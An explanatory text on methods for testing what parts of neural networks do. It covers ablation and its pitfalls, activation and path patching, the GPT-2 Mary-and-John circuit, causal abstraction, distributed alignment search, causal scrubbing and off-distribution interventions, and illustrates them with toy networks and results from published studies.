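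In an experiment on indirect object identification, a common task in this literature, features behaved much like the bed unit. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Researchers usually record the margin, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found features in the small language model GPT-2 that each respond to one name. Removing one lowered the margin by 0.67 on average when its name was the answer and had almost no effect otherwise. The features therefore contribute to the answer, but the model still chose correctly 98.4% of the time with the top five removed together.

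### Removing parts together

Single ablations also mislead when parts are redundant, as Leavitt and Morcos point out. In the network where Y is 1 if A or B is 1, removing only A or only B changes nothing.

Fakhar and Hilgetag found a stranger case in a network small enough to examine completely. They used an algorithm modelled on evolution to produce a network that plays Space Invaders. It takes in 12 numbers that summarise the screen and has six output units, one for each possible action. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human, so it had learned the game to some degree.

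They first removed the network's units one by one. Two of the inputs mattered a great deal, but most other units hardly mattered, and unit 0 seemed not to matter. They then cut the connections one by one, and the most damaging cut was to the connection from unit 0 to itself. Cutting that one connection therefore harmed the network more than removing all of unit 0, which removes that connection along with ten others.

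Unit 0 stands for "no action". One of the inputs, labelled −4, excites it strongly, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without that self-connection, unit 0 wins the competition among the outputs, and the player stands still until an alien shoots it. If unit 0 is removed altogether, the network can't choose "no action" and the game goes on. Cutting the connection from input −4 as well as the self-connection also restores the score. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect, first described in cats, in which a second lesion reverses the deficit caused by the first.

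Single lesions could not have revealed this, so Fakhar and Hilgetag also removed parts in combination and summarised the results with Shapley values. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it is a way to divide a joint payoff fairly. Start with none of the parts working and switch them on one at a time in a random order. When part i comes on, performance changes by

v(S and i) − v(S),

where S is the set of parts already on and v is the performance with only those parts working. The Shapley value of i is the average of this change over all possible orders. Interchangeable parts get equal values, a part that never makes a difference gets zero, and the values of all the parts add up to the performance of the whole.

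The redundant pair can be switched on in only two orders. In either order, the part that comes on first raises Y from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each part's Shapley value is therefore ½, its average contribution over the two orders, even though lesioning either part alone left Y unchanged.

However, two parts that must work together also get ½ each, because whichever is switched on second raises Y from 0 to 1. The Shapley value alone therefore cannot distinguish a part that has a spare from one that is indispensable. To tell these cases apart, Fakhar and Hilgetag take the value of the pair as a single unit and subtract the value that each part has when the other is missing. A negative result indicates that the parts overlap, and a positive one indicates that they depend on each other.

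| Y is 1 if | Y without A | Y without B | Y without both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 |

In the Space Invaders network, unit 0 came first in the Shapley ranking. The method attributed its importance to the self-connection and gave the connection from input −4 a large negative value, because that connection does harm in damaged networks without the brake. The ranking is an improvement on single lesions, but it doesn't measure a unit's importance in the intact network. A Shapley value averages over networks in which, on average, half of the other parts are missing, and removing unit 0 from the intact network still doesn't reduce performance. Fakhar and Hilgetag are clear that the values show how much a part contributes, but not what it computes. They used the ranking to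 decide where to look, then worked out the brake from the activity of four units over time. They could also only sample the combinations of parts, because the number of combinations doubles with every added part.

In a large model, single lesions may fail for a more basic reason. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) removed units one at a time from a language model with 250,880 units and measured how well the model still predicted the steps of its own written reasoning. Removing one unit typically had about a quarter of the effect of a meaningless change the size of a rounding error. The experimenters also removed units in 50 groups of 100. In every group, the individual effects added up to a negative number, but removing the whole group had a positive effect 90% of the time, so the sum usually had the wrong sign.

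### What goes in the gap

Surgically removing brain tissue leaves a hole, but removing a unit from an artificial neural network means replacing its activation with another number, because the next layer takes a number from every unit. That layer processes the replacement like any other activation.

In the toy network, h1 is 3 on the input (5, 2) and 0 on the input (2, 5), so its average over the two is 1.5.

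| h1 replaced with | y on (5, 2) | y on (2, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (ordinary run) | 3 | 3 |
| zero | 0 | 3 |
| its average, 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| its value on the other input | 0 | 6 |

Setting h1 to zero on (5, 2) leaves both hidden units at zero, which is their state when the two inputs are equal. The output unit therefore receives false information about the inputs, rather than no information. Replacing h1 with its average causes a smaller error on (5, 2) but makes the network wrong on (2, 5), where h1 contributed nothing. It also makes both hidden units positive at once, which no input can do.

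Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a part's activation does damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the original activation carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm the new value itself causes, either by making the network treat one input as another or by clashing with its other activations. Researchers who ablate a part usually want to measure only deletion.

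To fix this, Li and Janson search for the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones, averaged over the task. Every constant deletes all of the information, since a constant does not depend on the input. So if zero does more damage than the best constant, the excess must be spoofing. They measured this for the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the average, and 17.7% as much as a value taken from a random other input. If their argument is right, most of the damage that the common methods had measured on this task was caused by the replacement values.

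The optimal constant is not neutral either. Li and Janson grant that every available value may convey something. For h3, the unit that always outputs 10, the optimal constant is 10, so optimal ablation measures the unit's importance as zero. Zero ablation shows that nearly everything depends on it. Both results are correct, because the network needs h3's output but does not need that output to vary.

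No one kind of replacement always does more damage than another. In the image classifiers that Morcos and colleagues studied, replacing a unit's activation with its average did more damage than replacing it with zero, the reverse of what Li and Janson found. Sometimes the choice barely matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared zeros with averages for groups of units in several language models, and the resulting losses of accuracy were closely correlated.

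An experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how much the results of two replacements can differ. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Yavuz picked 12 units that each had a large effect when zeroed, then zeroed them together. The margin between the right and the wrong option fell by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units did nothing. The individual effects added up almost exactly to the combined effect, and zeroing the same 12 units lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. This is a strong result by the usual standards, and a researcher could easily report that the units hold the model's knowledge of capitals.

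Yavuz then replaced the activations of the 12 units with the values they take on other capital questions, which changed the margin by 1% or less. The activations were nearly the same on every question, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. The units must therefore contribute something other than the fact that the capital of France is Paris. They resemble h3, or the region Nif in the songbirds, which was necessary for the song although the song was stored elsewhere.

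The comparison with random units could not have revealed this. It shows that the chosen group is special, but a group can be special because the network relies on its constant output. Replacing the group's values with those from comparable inputs distinguishes this case from one where the group carries information about the particular input. However, all the replacement values came from capital questions in the same format, so the swap would have preserved any information common to them, such as that the model should answer with a letter. Yavuz therefore claims only that there is no sign of content specific to one question.

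*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these replacements on one scale. It uses pairs of statements that differ in a single detail, which makes one true and the other false. Suppose a unit has the value 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. On the true statement, keeping the 6 counts as a dose of +1, replacing it with 2 counts as −1, and replacing it with the midpoint, 4, counts as 0. Setting the unit to zero is then a dose of −2, which overshoots the value for the false statement. On the false statement, the unit's own value of 2 counts as +1, so zero is a dose of +2 and strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. An experimenter who sets a unit to zero or to its average therefore gives a different dose on every input, usually without knowing it.

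### Compensation within a single run

Even with a good replacement, the rest of the network may respond to the removal. McGrath and colleagues showed how large this response can be by comparing two measures of a part's importance. The direct effect is how much the part's own contribution to the residual stream changes the final score, with every other part held fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when the experimenter removes the part and everything downstream recomputes. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because a removal might also disrupt later parts.

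McGrath and colleagues tested a language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer than it had before, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which ordinarily lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it by less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. A small change in the output after removing a part is therefore weak evidence that the part is unimportant, and the researchers suspect that more important parts are better protected.

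This compensation only superficially resembles a brain's recovery. It happens within the calculation of a single token, and nothing is relearned, whereas Otchy's finches took hours to recover. The closer parallel is the mouse that kept its plan because the other hemisphere supplied it within the same trial. There is no interval before the network compensates in which to measure the loss. An experimenter can instead hold every later part at its ordinary value, which no neuroscientist can do in a brain, and so measure the loss without the compensation.

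Earlier researchers had seen backup heads in GPT-2 and suspected that they came from dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that the network learns not to rely on any of them. But McGrath's model was trained without dropout, so it was unclear why training would protect the network against damage that never occurred during training. The name "self-repair", which soon became standard, may make this seem more puzzling than it is.

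In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models processing ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was generally incomplete, but it varied widely from token to token and sometimes made up for more than the head had contributed.

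Part of the self-repair involved no reaction by any other head or unit. Before a transformer turns the residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies everything that remains. Very roughly, this made up for 30% of a head's direct effect. Another part came from what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose an early part adds 1 to a token's score, and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the early part, the later unit doesn't subtract anything, so the score falls by only 0.3, as though something had repaired the other 0.7. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair had a function, but came to think that many cases might be side effects of putting the model in a state it never normally enters. They doubted that there was a single explanation.

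Ahmad and colleagues argue that there is one, and that it is a general form of anti-erasure. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they first found the one or two units that carry most of the verdict on whether a statement is true. They then varied the dose at those units and measured how much each of 81 later units or directions contributed to the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

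contribution = constant + slope × dose.

For 52 of the 68, the slope was negative, meaning that they opposed the verdict less, or supported it more, as the main signal weakened. A component that switches on only after damage would instead give a flat line and then a jump. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the opposition is already present in the intact model and that ablation weakens it. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between reasonably well. But this is one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because their weights favour or suppress words like "true" and "false", so the share of counterweights among all components could be quite different.

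Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe the backups in GPT-2 small as dormant instead. On the task with Mary and John, three heads do most of the copying of the right name. Removing all three lowers the margin by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added up. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part by any measure that tests parts one at a time in the intact model. Their method removes the main heads first and then looks for heads whose removal matters more than it did before. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.94 at identifying the eight backups, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. To use it, researchers must already know which heads are the main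 ones.

Dormant backups and components that already work against the answer can both respond to the same removal. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair into its sources, again on the task with Mary and John. When they removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 of the lost margin. Heads that normally suppress the predicted name accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, and the net change in all other heads and MLP layers accounted for 0.51. Most of the remainder came from the rescaling of the stream.

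They also compared six models of different sizes that had the same training data. In each, they removed enough heads to directly take away 0.5 of the margin. The model with 410 million parameters recovered all of it and ended with a slightly larger margin than before. The model with 12 billion parameters still lost 0.38. The small model had more standing suppression to release, about 25% of its margin compared with 5% in the large model. A second family of models showed the same trend. If the trend holds for other tasks and for much larger models, removing one part at a time from those models will understate the part's importance less than it did in the small models where researchers first noticed self-repair.

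## What does swapping activations between inputs show?

Removing a part can show that a network needs it, but not what information it carries. Activation patching can show more, because the replacement value comes from a known input. A researcher with a hypothesis about the part can predict how the network should answer after the swap.

Suppose a language model answers 16 to "2 * (3 + 5) =" and 9 to "3 * (2 + 1) =", and a researcher suspects that a certain group of units holds the sum inside the brackets. That sum is 8 in the first problem and 3 in the second. The researcher runs the first problem again, overwrites the group's activations with those from the second problem, and lets the rest of the model compute as usual. If the group does hold the sum, the model now multiplies 2 by 3 and answers 6, which is the answer to neither problem, while other hypotheses about the same units predict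 other answers.

| If the units hold | the answer after the swap is |
|---|---|
| nothing the answer depends on | 16 |
| the number outside the brackets | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| the first number inside the brackets | 2 × (2 + 5) = 14 |
| the sum inside the brackets | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| the finished answer | 9 |

Zeroing the units might produce any wrong number, which would show only that the model's answer depends on them. A single 6 could still be a coincidence, but the hypothesis predicts an answer for every pair of problems, so the researcher can test it many times. The problems in each pair need a similar structure for the prediction to be clear. For example, "(1 + 2) * (3 + 5)" has two inner sums, and it isn't obvious which one the units should hold. But a researcher who tests only problems with similar structures may miss cases where the hypothesis fails.

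Neuroscientists cannot run this experiment on a brain, because they would have to record the exact state of a group of neurons in one trial and impose it on the same neurons in another, while leaving the rest of the brain unchanged. Microstimulation and optogenetics cannot give each neuron in the group the activity it had in the first trial.

### Restoring a run or damaging it

Researchers usually call the prompt they are studying "clean" and a similar prompt that lacks the crucial information "corrupt". They can patch in either direction. They can run the corrupt prompt, insert clean activations one part of the network at a time, and see whether this restores the right answer. Or they can run the clean prompt, insert corrupt activations, and see whether the network stops giving the right answer.

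The two directions can disagree completely. Suppose A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupt one.

| Y is 1 if | clean run, A damaged | corrupt run, A restored |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 (no loss) | 1 (full recovery) |
| A and B | 0 (total loss) | 0 (no recovery) |

Restoring activations finds parts that are enough to bring the answer back, while damaging them finds parts the network needs to produce it. Researchers who only damage activations will miss two parts that back each other up, and they will miss two parts that must work together if they only restore activations.

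The choice also matters when researchers test a whole circuit. They can restore the circuit's activations in a corrupt run or damage everything outside the circuit in a clean run, and in both cases the result should resemble the full model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that these are different tests. In the restored run, clean information can leave the circuit and reach the output through connections outside it. If the experimenter damages every connection outside the circuit, only the circuit's connections can carry clean information. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

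Causal tracing is a form of restoring. The experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the input tokens, which disrupts the model's answer, then restores the clean activations at one layer and token position at a time and measures how far the model recovers its original answer. This method needs no second prompt, but the noise can put the model in states that ordinary text would not produce. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) adds that the noise may have no effect where the activations are much larger than the noise.

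Ordinary patching changes a part's value for everything downstream, while path patching changes it only along chosen routes. Suppose a part P sends its value to Q, which doubles it, and the output is P + Q. On the original input P is 1, so the output is 1 + 2 = 3. On another input P is 4. Ordinary patching of that value into the original run gives 4 + 8 = 12. Patching only the route from P straight to the output gives 4 + 2 = 6, and patching only the route through Q gives 1 + 8 = 9.

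In a transformer, this takes several runs. The experimenter first runs both prompts and stores the activations. The experimenter then runs the original prompt again, giving one attention head, the sender, its value from the other prompt while holding all other heads at their original values, and records what the receiving part would compute. In the last run, again on the original prompt, the experimenter sets the receiving part to the recorded value and lets everything after it recompute as usual.

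### The circuit for Mary and John

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made the task with Mary and John a standard one in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They used path patching to work out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To their knowledge, this was the largest attempt yet to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, thought the circuit they found was perhaps the third well-understood one in any real model.

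GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, and its average margin was 3.56. Wang and colleagues took replacement activations from sentences that used the same templates but three unrelated names, and so had no right answer.

Wang and colleagues began at the output and worked backwards. Of the model's 144 attention heads, only a few in the last layers directly affected the margin. Three of these raised it, and they attend mostly to "Mary". When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then looked for the heads that make these three attend to "Mary" rather than "John", then for the heads that feed those, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes.

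| Heads | What they do in this sentence |
|---|---|
| previous token | copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| induction | at the second "John", use that copy to detect the repetition |
| duplicate token | at the second "John", attend to the first one and pass on its position |
| S-inhibition | at the end, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| name mover | at the end, attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
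| negative name mover | attend to the same name but lower its score |
| backup name mover | copy the name when an experimenter has removed the name movers |

One patching experiment showed what kind of information certain heads pass on, which ablation could not have revealed. The induction and duplicate token heads pass on something about "John", which could be the name or its position. When Wang and colleagues gave these heads activations from sentences with a changed position signal, the margin fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. With activations from sentences that repeated a different name in the same position, it fell less than 8% as much. The heads therefore pass on mainly where the repeated name first stood, and very little about which name it was.

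Wang and colleagues ran three tests on the finished circuit, including tests of faithfulness and minimality. To test faithfulness, they replaced every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences. The remaining circuit had a margin of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. To test minimality, they checked that each head in the circuit makes a difference in some version of the circuit, and each accounted for at least 1% of the original margin.

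Completeness is harder to pass. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave the two with similar margins. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal left the two margins up to 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the whole margin. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads scored better on faithfulness than the full circuit, coming within 0.1 of the model's margin, but did clearly worse on the easier completeness tests.

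The circuit also suggested a way to make GPT-2 fail. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues therefore inserted a sentence that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 then chose the wrong name 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, it was wrong only 0.4% of the time, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without the circuit, and that they did not fully understand why the failure happens. They also left the MLPs intact throughout, although the model cannot do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

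### What later tests of the circuit found

Miller and colleagues found that scores for this and other circuits depend heavily on seemingly minor details of the test procedure. For example, Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections between heads but tested it by replacing whole heads. The choice of replacement values also matters. Replacing values with averages, or with values from related prompts, removes only the information that differs among those prompts. Passing the test is therefore evidence that the circuit can do the part of the task that depends on the removed information, and other replacement values would test a different part.

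*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports more favourable results. On variants of the prompts, GPT-2 reused the same core heads with some additional input connections. The original circuit behaved unexpectedly when "Mary" appeared two or three times, but its heads still performed the same functions.

The most damaging result is that the circuit fails to reproduce most of GPT-2's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether the circuit chooses the same name as GPT-2 on each prompt. With averages as replacements, the two agreed on more than 99% of the prompts that GPT-2 gets right but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. The circuit still scored 0.956 out of 1 for faithfulness, because mistakes occur on fewer than 1% of prompts and barely affect the average score. When the replacement values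 came from individual three-name prompts instead, faithfulness fell to 0.644. The circuit then reproduced 40.6% of the mistakes but lost some of the right answers.

Zhang and colleagues next searched for heads that the circuit had left out. They added 63 combinations of a head and a token position, and on new prompts the share of mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on the right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding random heads, or shifting the scores towards the wrong name, did not work as well. So the 26 heads are a decent account of how GPT-2 gets the answer right, but they mostly don't explain why it fails on a given sentence.

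### Matching a network to a simpler model

The arithmetic example involved two causal models, the network and a simple model that adds the numbers in the brackets and then multiplies. Causal abstraction is the general theory of when such a simple model is a true simplification of a network. An alignment assigns each variable in the simple model to some part of the network and specifies which activations there correspond to which of the variable's values. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two always give matching results.

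Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network they built by hand. It takes two pairs of shapes and returns "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The simple model checks the first pair, checks the second, and compares the two results. In one run, the input is (triangle, triangle) and (triangle, square). Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". In a second run, the input is (square, triangle) and (triangle, triangle). Only the second pair matches, so the answer is again "false". If the second run's result for the first pair is put into the first run, neither pair counts as matching. The simple model then predicts "true", which is what the network outputs. With so few shapes, the researchers could check every swap by computer.

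Larger networks rarely match a simple model perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network's output agrees with the simple model's. We can test the hypothesis that h1 in the toy network holds the distance between the two inputs, using the inputs (5, 2), (9, 2) and (2, 5). Each row gives the run that receives the value of h1 and the run that supplies it.

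| Receiving run | Supplying run | Predicted y | Actual y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | (9, 2) | 7 | 7 |
| (9, 2) | (5, 2) | 3 | 3 |
| (5, 2) | (2, 5) | 3 | 0 |
| (9, 2) | (2, 5) | 3 | 0 |
| (2, 5) | (5, 2) | 3 | 6 |
| (2, 5) | (9, 2) | 7 | 10 |

Two of the six predictions are right, so the accuracy is 33%.

The same theory covers ablation as its simplest case. The simple model has three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the part has been ablated. With the switch off, the output is whatever the network ordinarily gives. With it on, the output is the impaired behaviour the researcher predicts, and the experiment tests that prediction. But no variable in this model stands for what the part represents, so, as Geiger and colleagues note, ablation can show whether a network uses a concept but not how. Testing a circuit by cutting all the connections outside it has the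 same form, with one switch for those connections.

### Learning where a variable is

In early studies of this kind, researchers had to guess which part of the network to align with each variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation, since a wrong guess can hide a structure that exists. A variable may also be spread over many units, none of which encodes it alone.

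Distributed alignment search, the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, replaces the guess with a search. It changes an activation vector by the rule

b becomes b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb).

Here b is the vector in the run that the experimenter changes (the base), and s is the vector at the same place in the run that supplies the new value (the source). The rows of the matrix R are directions in activation space, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Rb and Rs give the positions of b and s along these directions, and Rᵀ turns the difference between them into a change to the full vector. The result matches the source along the chosen directions and the base along every direction at right angles to them.

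Training adjusts only R, while the network's weights and the hypothesis stay fixed. For many pairs of inputs, the computer makes the swap, compares the network's output with the simple model's prediction, and adjusts R to reduce the mismatch. The trained R gives the location, within the activations, of a variable that the researcher has already defined.

The toy network needs only one direction, which weights h1 and h2 equally. With this R, the rule adds to each unit half the difference between the source's total activation and the base's. The hidden units are (3, 0) on the base input (5, 2) and (7, 0) on the source input (9, 2), so each unit gains 2. This changes the base's hidden units to (5, 2), and y is 7, as predicted. All six swaps now succeed, because the direction tracks h1 + h2, which equals the distance on every input. However, no ordinary input makes both hidden units positive,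 and researchers disagree about how far to trust results that depend on such states. A search that also allows curved alignments of any shape can fit almost any hypothesis.

Geiger and colleagues also trained a network on the task with pairs of shapes, instead of building it by hand. They couldn't tell from its weights whether it used the three-step recipe, but distributed alignment search found a set of directions in its activation space along which it did.

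### Testing a whole hypothesis at once

A network can pass a patching test for one variable even if the rest of the explanation is wrong. Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation in a single run. The researcher draws the proposed computation as a graph and says which part of the network corresponds to each step. This hypothesis implies that many activations are interchangeable. The researcher then makes all the replacements the hypothesis permits and checks whether the network still performs as well as before.

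Suppose a network takes three numbers, and the hypothesis is that part A computes whether the first is above 3, part B computes whether the second is, a later part computes whether at least one of them is, and part C does not matter. On the input (5, 6, 7), A's activation can come from a run on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also above 3. C's activation can come from any run. The method works back from the output and applies the same reasoning to the inputs of each part. One of Redwood Research's tests combined activations from up to 51 inputs in one run.

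The score is 100% if the network performs as well as it does intact, and 0% if it performs no better than it would with its answers shuffled. Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. A hypothesis about which heads matter scored 88% when it included details of one of the two checks the heads perform, 84% when it included details of the other, and 72% when it included both. The score fell because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements and has more ways to be wrong.

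The method also showed that the usual explanation of induction heads is incomplete. If "B" followed "A" earlier in the text, an induction head helps predict "B" after the next "A". The explanation of how it does this scored only 35% in a two-layer model. The score rose to 86% after the researchers revised the explanation to let the head match three tokens in a row instead of one and receive information by several more routes.

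An explanation can pass the test and still be wrong or incomplete. If two properties always occur together in the data, the method cannot show which of them a part detects. An explanation can also score better by leaving out heads that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers. The rest of the circuit can then seem to account for all of the performance.

A few months after publication, one of the researchers admitted they were unsure what scores like 20% or 50% meant. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both causal scrubbing and the circuit for Mary and John, later called the method's results on that circuit mediocre and doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. Another researcher replied that an explanation of how a tiny network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well. Both views can be true, but the evidence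 from the larger GPT-2 circuit better supports Shlegeris's.

### Finding the inputs on which an explanation holds

The 33% accuracy for h1 comes entirely from swaps between (5, 2) and (9, 2), which work in both directions. Every swap that involves (2, 5) fails. The hypothesis that h1 holds the distance is right whenever x1 is larger than x2, but someone who saw only the percentage might have rejected it.

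Li, Tan and colleagues turned this observation into a method in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026). They choose a task, keep only the inputs the model answers correctly, and find a candidate alignment, for example with distributed alignment search. They then link two inputs if swapping activations between them gives the predicted result in both directions, and look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, which shows whether the grouping extends beyond the inputs they tested.

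In Li and colleagues' simplest experiment, a version of GPT-2 small learned to decide whether "(o1 and o2) or o3" is true, where each o stands for a comparison of two symbols. At one place in the model, the activations seemed to hold the final answer, with an accuracy of about 78%. The swaps worked among inputs for which "o1 and o2" was false. In those cases the answer is the same as o3, so the activations held o3 rather than the final answer. Li and colleagues added "o1 and o2" to the hypothesis as a separate variable, repeated the procedure, and found a place that held o1. They thus recovered the structure of the formula step by step and ruled out "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)", which always gives the same answers but computes them differently.

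They also studied how the language model Gemma-2-2B looks up information in its prompt. The prompt contained ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of pairs of inputs were linked, but the hypothesis worked well when the relevant statement was one of the first three or the last, and poorly for the six in between. A classifier that used features from inside the model picked out new inputs on which the accuracy was 98%. However, the method discards every input that the model gets wrong, so it cannot provide the explanation of errors that Zhang and colleagues found missing.

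The last experiment looked for the directions in which Llama-3.1-8B represents the language spoken in a city. Overall accuracy was 14.3%, but it was around 98% when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. Li and colleagues conclude that the directions do not represent language in general. The high scores within each group are also weaker evidence than they look, because the hypothesis predicts that a swap between two English-speaking cities will change nothing, and swapping activations that carry no information about language would also change nothing.

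## Can an intervention create the behaviour it seems to reveal?

If a researcher runs the toy network on (5, 2) and forces h2 from 0 to 4, the output rises from 3 to 7. The result is exact, but no input makes both hidden units positive. The experiment shows what the network would output in a state it never reaches without intervention, so it is not evidence of what the network does in use.

An off-distribution activation is an internal state that an intervention produces but ordinary inputs rarely or never do. Distributed alignment search, which learns what direction to swap, relied on such states when it passed all six tests on the toy network. One swap set the hidden units to (5, 2), whereas ordinary inputs with a distance of 7 produce (7, 0) or (0, 7). This doesn't undermine the claim that the output depends only on the sum of the two units, because all three states sum to 7 and give the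 same output. But it would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know which units are active when the distance is 7.

### How far interventions push a network

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, asked how common this is and answered partly with geometry. Suppose the ordinary states of two units fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). Taking the first unit's value from the state (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives the patched state (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex region (one without dents or holes) where swapping single units' values never produces a state outside the region is a box whose sides are parallel to the units' axes.

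Grant and colleagues also tested how closely three methods reproduce natural activations in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first is steering by an average difference. The second replaces the activation with a reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild activations from a small number of features. The third is a version of distributed alignment search. They compared the altered activations with the natural ones each method was meant to imitate, using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points of one cloud must travel on average to form the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between sets of natural activations. They stress that this does not refute the conclusions other researchers have drawn with these methods.

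Whether such a departure matters depends on the claim. Grant and colleagues call it harmless if it makes no difference to the computation that the claim is about, as with (5, 2) in place of (7, 0). They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or route that is silent on ordinary inputs of that kind. Their example has four activations, a, b, c and d, which feed three units:

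u1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)

u3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network answers "A" if the three units add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. Inputs of each class produce two possible states. A researcher subtracts the average B state from the average A state, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds this difference to each B state to try to turn it into an A.

| State (a, b, c, d) | u1 | u2 | u3 | Sum |
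|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first B state, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| second B state, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network classifies both shifted states as A, so the experiment seems to have worked, but the first is classified as A entirely because of u3, which no ordinary input of either class activates. The researcher's target, the average A state (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), has a sum of 0, so the network would not classify it as A.

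A hidden pathway can also cause a change in behaviour that appears only later. Grant and colleagues add a third possible answer, C, which depends on u3 and on a signal from elsewhere in the network. After the shift, the first B state still gives "A" when that signal is weak, but gives "C" once the signal exceeds 0.75, rather than the 1.25 needed in an ordinary run. Researchers can't test every context, and one who tested only contexts with a weak signal would see nothing wrong.

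Their remedy adds a second goal to the training of distributed alignment search. The altered activation should still produce the right output, but it should also lie close to the average of natural activations that have the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, giving this goal a small weight brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. In a small artificial task, training on this goal alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. It also worked better when the researchers learned the directions on one group of classes and tested them on another.

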